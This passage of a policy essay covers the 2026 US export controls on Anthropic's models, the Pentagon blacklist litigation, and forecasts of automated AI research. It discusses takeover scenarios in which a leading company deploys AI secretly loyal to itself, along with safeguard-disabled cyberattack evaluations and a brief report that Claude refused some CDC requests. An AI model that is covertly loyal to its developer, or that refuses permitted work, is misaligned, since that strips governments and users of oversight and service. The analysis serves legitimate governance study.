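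On June 26, Commerce let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, and restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Under the terms Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described, as reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about any malicious activity it found, and to help with standards for later models.

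Anthropic's own list of commitments was longer. It promised to give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that they could test the models and their safeguards before release. It also promised staff and compute for government research. And it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but rejects more harmless coding requests. Some of these commitments continued earlier cooperation, and the executive order had made such cooperation voluntary. But Anthropic could hardly negotiate freely while the government was keeping its newest product off the market.

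On June 26, another company released its new models only to a small group of partners at first, at the government's request, and told the government who those partners were, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* had already concluded that a developer now needs the government's permission to release a frontier model.

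### Whether the letter was lawful

Commerce normally creates an export control by publishing a rule, often after public comment. Its regulations also let it send one company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American chip companies about specific Chinese customers, and doesn't publish them. No earlier letter had covered every foreigner.

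The order applied to people inside the United States through the deemed export rule. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in its office, the law treats this as an export to Canada. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are exempt.

It is less clear what counts as the technology when the product is an AI model. Rozenshtein thought the weights fitted the law best, because they are the technology itself. But customers use Fable 5 without its weights leaving the servers, so a control on weights would affect almost nobody except Anthropic's foreign engineers. It could also exclude the researchers best able to fix the safeguards. A control on dangerous outputs, such as working attack code, might also be lawful, but most users never ask for them. To justify cutting off all foreign users, the government had to argue either that using the model remotely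 was an export or that the safeguards were too weak to prevent dangerous outputs.

Mayer Brown doubted the first argument. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had treated remote use of software as outside export control, and companies had relied on those opinions since. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power. The letter also cited a regulation about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, which doesn't clearly support a ban that also covered Canadians.

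Rozenshtein, who had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Pentagon case, nevertheless called the legal framework for the export order at least plausible on its face. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but Commerce lifted the controls less than three weeks later.

### The Pentagon's blacklist

The dispute with the Pentagon had begun in the autumn of 2025. The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military already allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. When the Pentagon asked for a contract that permitted "all lawful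 uses", Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic set the limit on autonomous warfare because it thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for it, and a mistake could be grave. It defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a use could be legal and still be wrong.

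On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the government. Hegseth might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military.

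Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. In California, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, had denied it a chance to respond first, and had no reasonable basis for the designation.

By then the government had conceded much of its case. It had argued that Anthropic could secretly access Claude after delivery, but it came to accept that Anthropic had no such access and that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust the company. Lin also thought the government's behaviour contradicted its stated fear of sabotage. Hegseth had proposed to declare Anthropic essential to national security only days before he declared it a threat, and his department kept negotiating with the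 company afterwards, telling it "we are very close here". Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which upheld the second designation two to one on September 25, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's holding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a national-security risk in the continued use of Claude in its information systems by the department and its contractors. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

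Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but it cannot order those contractors to avoid Anthropic altogether.

The judges disagreed mainly about trust. Nobody can yet confirm from a model's weights what its training has done to it, so every customer has to trust the developer to some extent. Lin concluded that this couldn't justify singling out Anthropic, because the same is true of every supplier. The majority thought weighing such risks was Hegseth's job. Its reasoning could apply to almost any AI company that has a dispute with the Pentagon. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, objects to the uncertainty this creates for all contractors.

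Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even when nobody has shown hostility or a bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

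### What each side could do to the other

The government's strongest power was its ability to act quickly. On a Friday evening, it took a product away from hundreds of millions of people with one letter, without a new law, a court order or soldiers. The blacklist worked more slowly, by threatening Anthropic's other customers. Losing $200 million would barely have hurt a company that investors had valued at $965 billion, but losing every customer that also worked for the Pentagon could have ruined it. Anthropic gave the appeals court evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

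The courts did check this power, but nearly six months passed between the blacklist and Lin's ruling. In April, the appeals court had refused to suspend the designation in the meantime, because it gave more weight to the military's needs during an active conflict than to one company's finances.

Anthropic's power depended on where its model was running. It can change Fable 5's safeguards at any time for everyone who uses the model. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial Claude refused some of its requests, and it had to wait for Anthropic and its partners to fix this. But Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude Gov, the military's version, and the limits on that use exist only in the contract. Anthropic can still decide how to train the next version and whether to sell it.

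Refusing to sell gave Anthropic little leverage by itself. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. If all the leading developers had insisted on the same two limits, he might have had to accept them or make do with much weaker models. Still, the Pentagon couldn't replace Claude immediately and gave itself up to 180 days to remove it. In a June memorandum, the president told national-security agencies to use several AI suppliers and keep operational control of their own systems, which reduces any one company's leverage.

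The main argument for giving the government the last word is that military decisions belong with an elected president rather than the head of an AI company, whom voters can't remove. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier of critical AI creates too much uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander can't plan on using software if its maker might object. A similar argument supports letting the government stop a release, because a dangerous cyber capability could do its damage long before Congress passed a law.

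But elected governments can also use AI to escape the checks that make them accountable. If AI replaces the people who would otherwise carry out mass surveillance, the company supplying it may be one of the few parties left who can refuse. A developer also knows better than its customers where its model fails. These arguments support a company's right to refuse certain work and to say so publicly, but not a right to interfere secretly with a model it has already delivered. Anthropic did not claim that right.

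The two sides were closer on the government's power to block a release than the fight suggests. Anthropic said the government should be able to stop unsafe deployments through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein also wanted Congress to set standards and a defined procedure. Mayer Brown noted that Commerce could publish technical thresholds that would apply to every developer. The best reason to want any of these measures is that it would have made it much harder for the government to use the power against a company for its politics.

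### Countries that depend on foreign models

Foreign users had even less say than Anthropic. Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that businesses and governments in allied countries lost Fable 5 without warning and usually without any contractual remedy. Buying access through a large cloud provider didn't help, because the order bound Anthropic. Companies that had built the model into their daily operations had to stop in the middle of tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski worry most about cyber defence, where a country might lose the best models while its attackers keep using open-weight models or ordinary commercial accounts.

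They draw three lessons from June. First, a government can withdraw a model by administrative order at any time, and few organisations had planned for that. Second, the United States acted without published criteria and at first made no exception for allies. Third, the precedent is unlikely to be limited to one company or administration. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

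In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis disagreed with the more alarmed European reactions. He thought the order might have been justified or disproportionate, but that it was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. That seems right, since American customers lost the models too. But a hospital or bank that depends on a model suffers the same harm from losing it, whether or not it was the intended target.

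Woodward and Rogoyski consider it unrealistic for nearly all countries to reduce their dependence on foreign AI by building their own frontier models. The United States and China control about 90% of the relevant compute. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, and a single large training run will probably cost over $1 billion by 2027. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while one frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Many national programmes also rely on the United States, the country they are trying to depend on less. About 70% of the sovereign AI projects in one index have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

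Woodward and Rogoyski recommend cheaper forms of national capability:

| Form | What the country does | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inference (running finished models) | Runs open-weight or licensed models on its own hardware for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Data and governance | Controls national data and gains legal power to audit AI systems | Modest |
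| National models | Adapts open-weight models to local languages and needs | Under $10 million per model |
| Evaluation and talent | Tests models independently and trains people to operate them | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

They also advise important organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, and to keep an open-weight model as a fallback. Each organisation should store the weights itself, because a government can close a download site as easily as a paid service. It also needs access to hardware that can run the model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for its Kimi K3 model, which would be a serious expense for a town council, though not for a state.

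The fallback would be weaker than the models it replaced. In July 2026, British and American government testers had AI models attack a simulated company network, where a full break-in took 32 steps. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the leading American models completed 28.5 steps on average and Kimi K3 completed 17. Kimi K3 finished all 32 steps once in ten attempts, while the best closed models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get that performance. Much defensive work, such as sorting through logs or deciding which flaws to patch first, doesn't need a frontier model.

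Countries can't buy guaranteed access to American models, so Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to negotiate for it. They suggest published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exceptions for allies. They also think promises may not be enough, and cite Europe's decision to pay for its own satellite navigation system, Galileo. Despite decades of alliance, the United States could always deny Europe its GPS signal in a crisis. Galileo was expensive but possible, while most countries can't build their own frontier AI. They therefore have little to bargain with unless they act together or control something the producers need, as the Netherlands does with ASML.

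Woodward and Rogoyski address the objection that controls on models are futile. US limits on exporting strong encryption failed in the 1990s because the knowledge spread anyway. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that even a control that eventually fails can do real harm for months or years while AI is improving quickly. Another objection is that AI's hacking abilities may level off, so that an older model would be good enough. They would welcome that but think it unwise to plan on it, since the best public models improved nearly sixfold in 18 months on one British test.

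The strongest objection is that what happened in June was an aberration, which the government corrected within three weeks. Woodward and Rogoyski answer that governments tend to reuse tools that have worked, and they point to the new arrangements for reviewing models before release. They admit that they are generalising from a single case. Their answer has looked somewhat stronger since November, when Commerce extended its chip controls to Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. That rule has a different target, but it also restricts access to a service rather than the export of a physical good.

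## A company that pulls ahead through automated AI research

The Commerce Department could withdraw Fable 5 in an evening partly because the United States did not yet depend on it for defence. A week earlier, Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had described how that might change in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026). Cotra argued that once AI does AI research, the leading company might pull so far ahead of its rivals that governments would need its help to defend themselves against the company's own AI systems.

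### From a small lead to dependence

Cotra first argues that defenders need AI to counter attackers who use it, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers now need AI to find the flaws that an attacker's AI could exploit, and she expects auditors, police forces and armies to need it as well.

Automated AI research hasn't yet made anyone dependent on a single company. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another in capability for about two years, so a government that distrusts one company's model can use another's to check it.

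Automated research could turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose one company is a few months ahead when its systems become as good as human AI researchers. If those systems then speed up research enormously, the company will make far more progress in those months than it would today. Its rivals' systems may be too weak to detect or stop what the leader's systems can do, in which case people would have to rely on the leader's own systems, such as Claude, to protect them from those same systems.

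The leading company could exploit its lead in two ways, neither of which requires the AI to escape the company's control. It could supply the police and the armed forces with AI that is secretly loyal to the company. Or it could keep its best system to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military, which Cotra thinks is plausible if progress is fast enough.

The need for AI in cyber defence is already growing, which is why Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to defenders of important software. The rest is a prediction, and most of it depends on how much faster research becomes.

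### What a three-month lead would be worth

If a capability doubles every d months, and a rival reaches each level g months after the leader, the leader's capability is 2^(g/d) times the rival's.

METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours. The table shows how many times longer the leader's horizon would be at that pace and at two faster ones.

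| Doubling time | One-month lead | Three-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1 month | 2 | 8 | 64 |
| 2 weeks | 4.5 | 90 | 8,200 |

When the leading company's AI can do 27-hour tasks, the AI of a rival three months behind can do 15-hour tasks at today's pace of progress. If the length of tasks AI can do doubled every two weeks, the rival's AI could only do tasks of about 18 minutes.

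Time horizon measures task length, and a company whose AI handles tasks 90 times longer does not have 90 times as much power. Equal ratios of task length don't mean equal differences in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that the tenfold step from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the tenfold step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The doubling time seems reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task and found that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

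The fixed gap is also an assumption, since a rival might close it by copying the leader, or fall further behind if the leader used its profits to buy up chips. The leader would be ahead by a factor of 90 only if the fast period lasted for its whole lead. If the leader doubled its horizon every two weeks for only six weeks, and progressed at today's pace for the other seven, the factor would be 11. If it then reached some limit, the rival would reach the same limit three months later and the advantage would disappear. The leader's power therefore depends on whether it can use those few months to do something that others can't undo.

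### Whether AI research can keep speeding itself up

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would certainly follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) showed that it might not, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. For an explosion to occur, each generation of AI has to add enough research to overcome this growing difficulty.

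They looked for the point at which progress would keep accelerating even if a company stopped adding people and chips. This requires the product of three numbers to exceed one:

- The return to research is the growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth in research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less computing to reach the same capability. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have roughly tripled each year, which makes the return 1.
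- The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5. In practice, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale.
- The response of research to capability is the increase in research productivity from one more point on the index.

The product exceeds one if an extra point makes research more than about 15% more productive, since 1/6.5 is about 0.15. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has added around 9% since coding agents appeared, so the product is about 0.6. At that level, AI helps research, but progress would slow if the supply of people and chips stopped growing. They call this a rough calculation from poor data, and they think the 9% has been rising.

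Even if the product is above one, progress might speed up only temporarily. Suppose training a model takes two processes that cost the same, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, training would still cost half as much as before, so overall efficiency would only double. AI is more likely to speed up work with results that are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, than to find a better design for the whole model.

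A company could also get much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration. Its benchmark scores would rise quickly, but its effect on the economy or on an army might stay modest. Cotra's argument depends on a broad acceleration, because the leading company has to outperform governments at defence as well as other AI labs at coding.

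### Chips as a bottleneck

Researchers have to test their ideas, and testing takes chips. A million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. Economists describe this with a production function in which K is compute, L is research labour from people or AI, and Y is research output:

Y = (0.5K^ρ + 0.5L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ describes how easily compute (K) and labour (L) replace each other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable, and below zero a shortage of either limits how much the other can raise output (Y). At ρ = −1, the formula simplifies to Y = 2KL/(K + L), so output is 1 when K and L are both 1. Ten times as much labour then raises output to about 1.8, and no amount of labour can raise it beyond 2 unless the company also adds chips.

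The next table shows results for other values with compute held fixed. Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is below 1 when each input limits the other.

| ρ | σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | no limit |

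The first four rows show fairly similar effects from ten times the labour but completely different effects from unlimited labour. A modest speed-up today is therefore weak evidence about whether progress will hit a ceiling later.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ, which measures how easily compute and researchers can replace each other, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their data contained 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over the period. If companies responded by using much more compute per employee, that suggests compute can replace researchers.

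In their first model, they estimated σ at 2.58, which means that AI labour could largely make up for a lack of chips. Their second model assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

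The results disagree completely, and the data can't show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute at every company in every year. The second model defines the number of experiments as research compute divided by training compute, so this assumption makes that number the same for every company and year. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The one-third figure is also doubtful, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

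Whitfill and Wu also helped write the September 2026 paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive. It proposes that AI companies randomly assign different amounts of labour and compute to their research teams and compare the results. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Another model from the autumn, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), leaves out experimental compute and treats the research tasks that only people can do as the bottleneck. Better AI can help by doing the tasks it already does more cheaply or by taking over more of the human ones. If research needs every task, cheaper AI labour alone eventually stops helping, because people become the scarce input.

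A limit on chips would not necessarily help the leader's rivals, because the world's supply of compute is still growing and a company with better AI may earn more and buy a larger share of it. Cunningham and colleagues include this financial loop in their fuller model. The loop is slower than one that runs entirely in software, and outsiders can see it because data centres take months or years to build. But it is closer to Altman's scenario of a firm that takes everyone else's compute.

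### How much AI already speeds up research

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, working under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models. A consistent bias in those ratings would affect both months, so the rise matters more than the exact share.

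METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its employees from August 12 to October 29. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models in the analysis. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

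Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted it, saying it could help other developers speed up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks, which is needed to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

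In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out what the estimate would imply for researchers. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, so doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If experiments and labour matter equally, as in the ρ = 0 row above, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. She then raised the figure to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about 12.

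If AI alone made Anthropic's algorithms improve two to three times as fast, ρ = −1 would be too pessimistic, because it caps the speedup at 2. However, added compute may also have contributed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that a company with more productive researchers would want to give them more chips. In one model he uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling labour speeds progress up by a factor of 1.46, while doubling both inputs doubles it. Once he allows for added chips, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. His argument concerns what Anthropic had reason to do, and only the company's own figures could show how much compute it added.

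Some evidence also suggests that the acceleration is narrow. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated time horizons with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times longer than the one OpenAI measured and 41 times longer than Google's. A company that automates only the checkable parts of research may still move faster, so the dispute is partly about which tasks matter.

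Anthropic has not pulled away so far. On November 9, 2026, it released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174 on the ECI, five points above the previous best. On November 17, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's new model roughly tied it. If AI has sped up research at Anthropic, it has probably sped up research at OpenAI by a similar amount, or OpenAI has kept up some other way. The index doesn't cover models that either company has kept private. Mowshowitz notes that the acceleration at Anthropic is much clearer once its internal models are included, so a near tie between released models is weaker evidence than it seems that the companies are level.

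### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A lead in AI would last longer if its holder could turn it into a lead in everything else. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argued that a country leading in AI might eventually produce nearly all the world's output without attacking anyone.

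If two economies both grow by 3% a year, the ratio between their sizes stays the same. Davidson's argument requires growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger. This could happen if AI and robots did most of the work, because an economy could then use its output to build more workers, including researchers, instead of waiting for its population to grow.

As an extreme illustration, suppose an economy's growth rate doubles whenever its size doubles, and one country starts out twice as large as its rival. By the time the leader has grown fivefold, the rival has grown by only two thirds, and the leader is six times as large. A head start and a growth rate that rises with size are enough to produce this gap, without secret technology or war.

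That dependence is the weak point, because if ideas and machines spread across borders, each country's growth depends on the size of the world economy, and small countries grow faster too. To pull ahead, the leader would have to keep its best AI to itself or charge enough for it to capture most of the benefit.

A country is in a much better position to outgrow the rest of the world than a company. An economy with a quarter of world output has to triple relative to everyone else to reach half. A company with 1% has to grow 99-fold relative to everyone else, and no company today earns even that much. It would also need land, power stations and mines, all of which some government controls. A company could realistically outgrow the world only with its home country's help, or by becoming so important to that country's economy that the government would not act against it.

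### What could hold the leader back

The objection that rivals catch up is the easiest to support with evidence. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about three months, employees change jobs, and labs publish some of their methods. Anthropic redacted the METR report because it contained secrets that could speed up a competitor, which supports the objection because such secrets could also leak.

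But copying often depends on access to the leader's products. A competitor can't train on the answers of a model that nobody outside the company can use. If AI did most of the research, fewer people would know how the best methods worked. With a doubling time of two weeks, a competitor that cut the gap from three months to one month would still be behind by a factor of 4.5.

Another objection is that the world changes more slowly than software. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI's capabilities will keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how people and organisations change. A new drug still needs trials, a weapon needs a factory and test flights, and a company that wants to use AI has to reorganise its work.

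The time it takes to build factories is a strong reason to doubt that one firm could take over the economy within months, since a lead of a few months would end before most of them were finished. This argument is weaker where software can do the damage by itself. Breaking into networks, manipulating markets and spreading propaganda need little new equipment, and attackers don't have to wait for their victims to reorganise. The leader might therefore be able to disrupt governments long before it could replace them.

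Governments could also intervene first. The June order showed that Washington can stop an AI company within hours, and a company with superhuman software still has offices, staff and data centres where police can reach them. Linch, a reader of Cotra's essay, thought partial or full nationalisation much more likely than a company overpowering the state. A foreign government that feared the leading company might sabotage it.

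Intervention works only if officials notice the lead while they can still manage without the company. METR examined Anthropic with the company's permission, and Anthropic decided what METR could publish. Anthropic's June promise of testing before release might not cover a model it never meant to release. Officials would also hesitate to shut down a company whose AI was protecting their networks. Cotra's case is strongest here, because dependence could build up through ordinary purchases that each made sense at the time.

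### Cotra's remedies

Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. A third party would have to check that they did both.

The sales rule deals with both secrecy and copying. Rivals could use the leader's best model for their own research, and governments could use it for defence, so no company could keep a private lead for long. The rule would also reveal how capable the best models were.

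The rule has two problems. First, some models are dangerous to sell, and a strict version would have forced Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to anyone, without the safeguards it put on Fable 5. The rule could allow sales only to vetted buyers, but then someone would have to choose them. Second, the owner could still get far more work out of a model than its customers could. It could run a million copies for its own research and sell everyone else the remaining capacity at a high price. To be effective, the rule would probably need to limit how much of its compute a company could reserve for itself.

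Training models to obey the law would make it harder for a chief executive to use them against the government. Cotra also wants internal controls so that nobody can secretly train the model to do otherwise. But inspectors can't yet tell from a model's weights whom it is loyal to, so they would have to watch the training itself. The rule also gives much power to whoever writes the law, which is why Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for everything lawful. And it would not stop a company from outgrowing its rivals legally.

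She considered a third option, keeping several companies at the same level, but set it aside because it would be hard to arrange and because close competition leaves less time for safety work. A company only a week ahead of a competitor may be unable to delay a model that behaves badly in tests, whereas one with a comfortable lead can.

The faster AI progresses, the more of its advantage a leading company loses by pausing. With a two-week doubling time, a leader that paused for a month to fix a problem would see its three-month advantage fall from a factor of 90 to 20 if its rival kept going. At today's pace, the same pause would reduce it from 1.8 to 1.5. Yet faster progress also gives the leader more reason to pause, because it has less time to understand each new system.

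Slowing everyone's research would ease the conflict, because the leader's advantage depends on the doubling time as well as the gap. If doubling continued to take 3.6 months, a company could keep a three-month lead and use some of it for safety work without getting far ahead of the others. Tadepalli's analysis suggests limiting the compute that companies use for research and development, which would have a large effect if he is right about the cause of the acceleration. The limit would have to cover every serious developer, including those in China, or whoever ignored it would take the lead.

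## A national project to build superintelligence

Some Americans who expect AI to automate research doubt that China would accept a limit on it. They want the US government to reach superintelligence first, through a national effort like the Manhattan Project. By December 2026 the government had announced no such project. It had formed closer ties with AI companies, but the companies still owned the frontier models and most of the compute.

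### Aschenbrenner's forecast

The best-known case for a state project comes from *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any mental work a person can, would arrive by 2027. He expected automated research to lead quickly from there to superintelligence. In his summary of the essays, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) reproduced, he predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, because he thinks no startup can handle superintelligence.

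Aschenbrenner left open who would legally own the compute. The government might hire the AI labs and cloud companies as it hires Lockheed Martin, or form a joint venture with them. Either way, the national security agencies would be in charge, the core researchers would move to a secure site, and the chain of command would end with the president. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach calls this the largest peacetime nationalisation of industry in American history, and points out that Aschenbrenner says in the same essays that he would almost never support heavy government involvement in industry.

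Aschenbrenner thought a lead of a year or two could be as decisive as the advantage the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. He also wanted the lead so that the project could stop for several months to fix a dangerous system.

American models are now only three to nine months ahead of Chinese ones, so the project would have to lengthen the lead. Merging the labs might do this by pooling the compute now divided among competing American companies. Better security would help too, because a spy who copied the weights and research methods would erase much of the lead. Aschenbrenner wants the labs guarded as closely as the B-21 stealth bomber.

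Two months after the essays appeared, Kannegieter argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) that the forecast of AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. AI has since improved about as fast as Aschenbrenner expected. His political forecast still has time to come true, but so far the government has chosen a much looser arrangement.

### The commission's Manhattan Project

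The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal on November 19, 2024. According to MeriTalk, the first of its 32 recommendations was to establish a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission defined AGI as AI that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to superintelligence.

Under this plan, companies would own the compute. Congress would fund multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give the project a DX rating, the highest priority in defence procurement. Suppliers have to fill DX orders before any others.

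The commission didn't say who would command the project. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the work would have to be done through contracts with AI companies and that "we sort of left that to the executive branch". He said it was critical for the United States to be the first mover, but the commission gave no figure for the lead it expected. Its argument for a race also has a serious gap, because it offered little evidence that China's government was racing to AGI.

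The money would be easier to find than the chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of US GDP. The same share of a $30 trillion economy is $120 billion. At $3 billion to $5 billion per 100,000 chips, that would buy 2.4 million to 4 million. Manufacturers probably couldn't make that many extra chips at short notice, so the project would have to take chips that companies had ordered for themselves, which might make the DX rating more important than the budget.

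### What Washington has done

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. The order compares the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, but the mission aims to speed up science with AI. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect the supercomputers and data of its 17 national laboratories so that AI models can use them to run experiments and test hypotheses.

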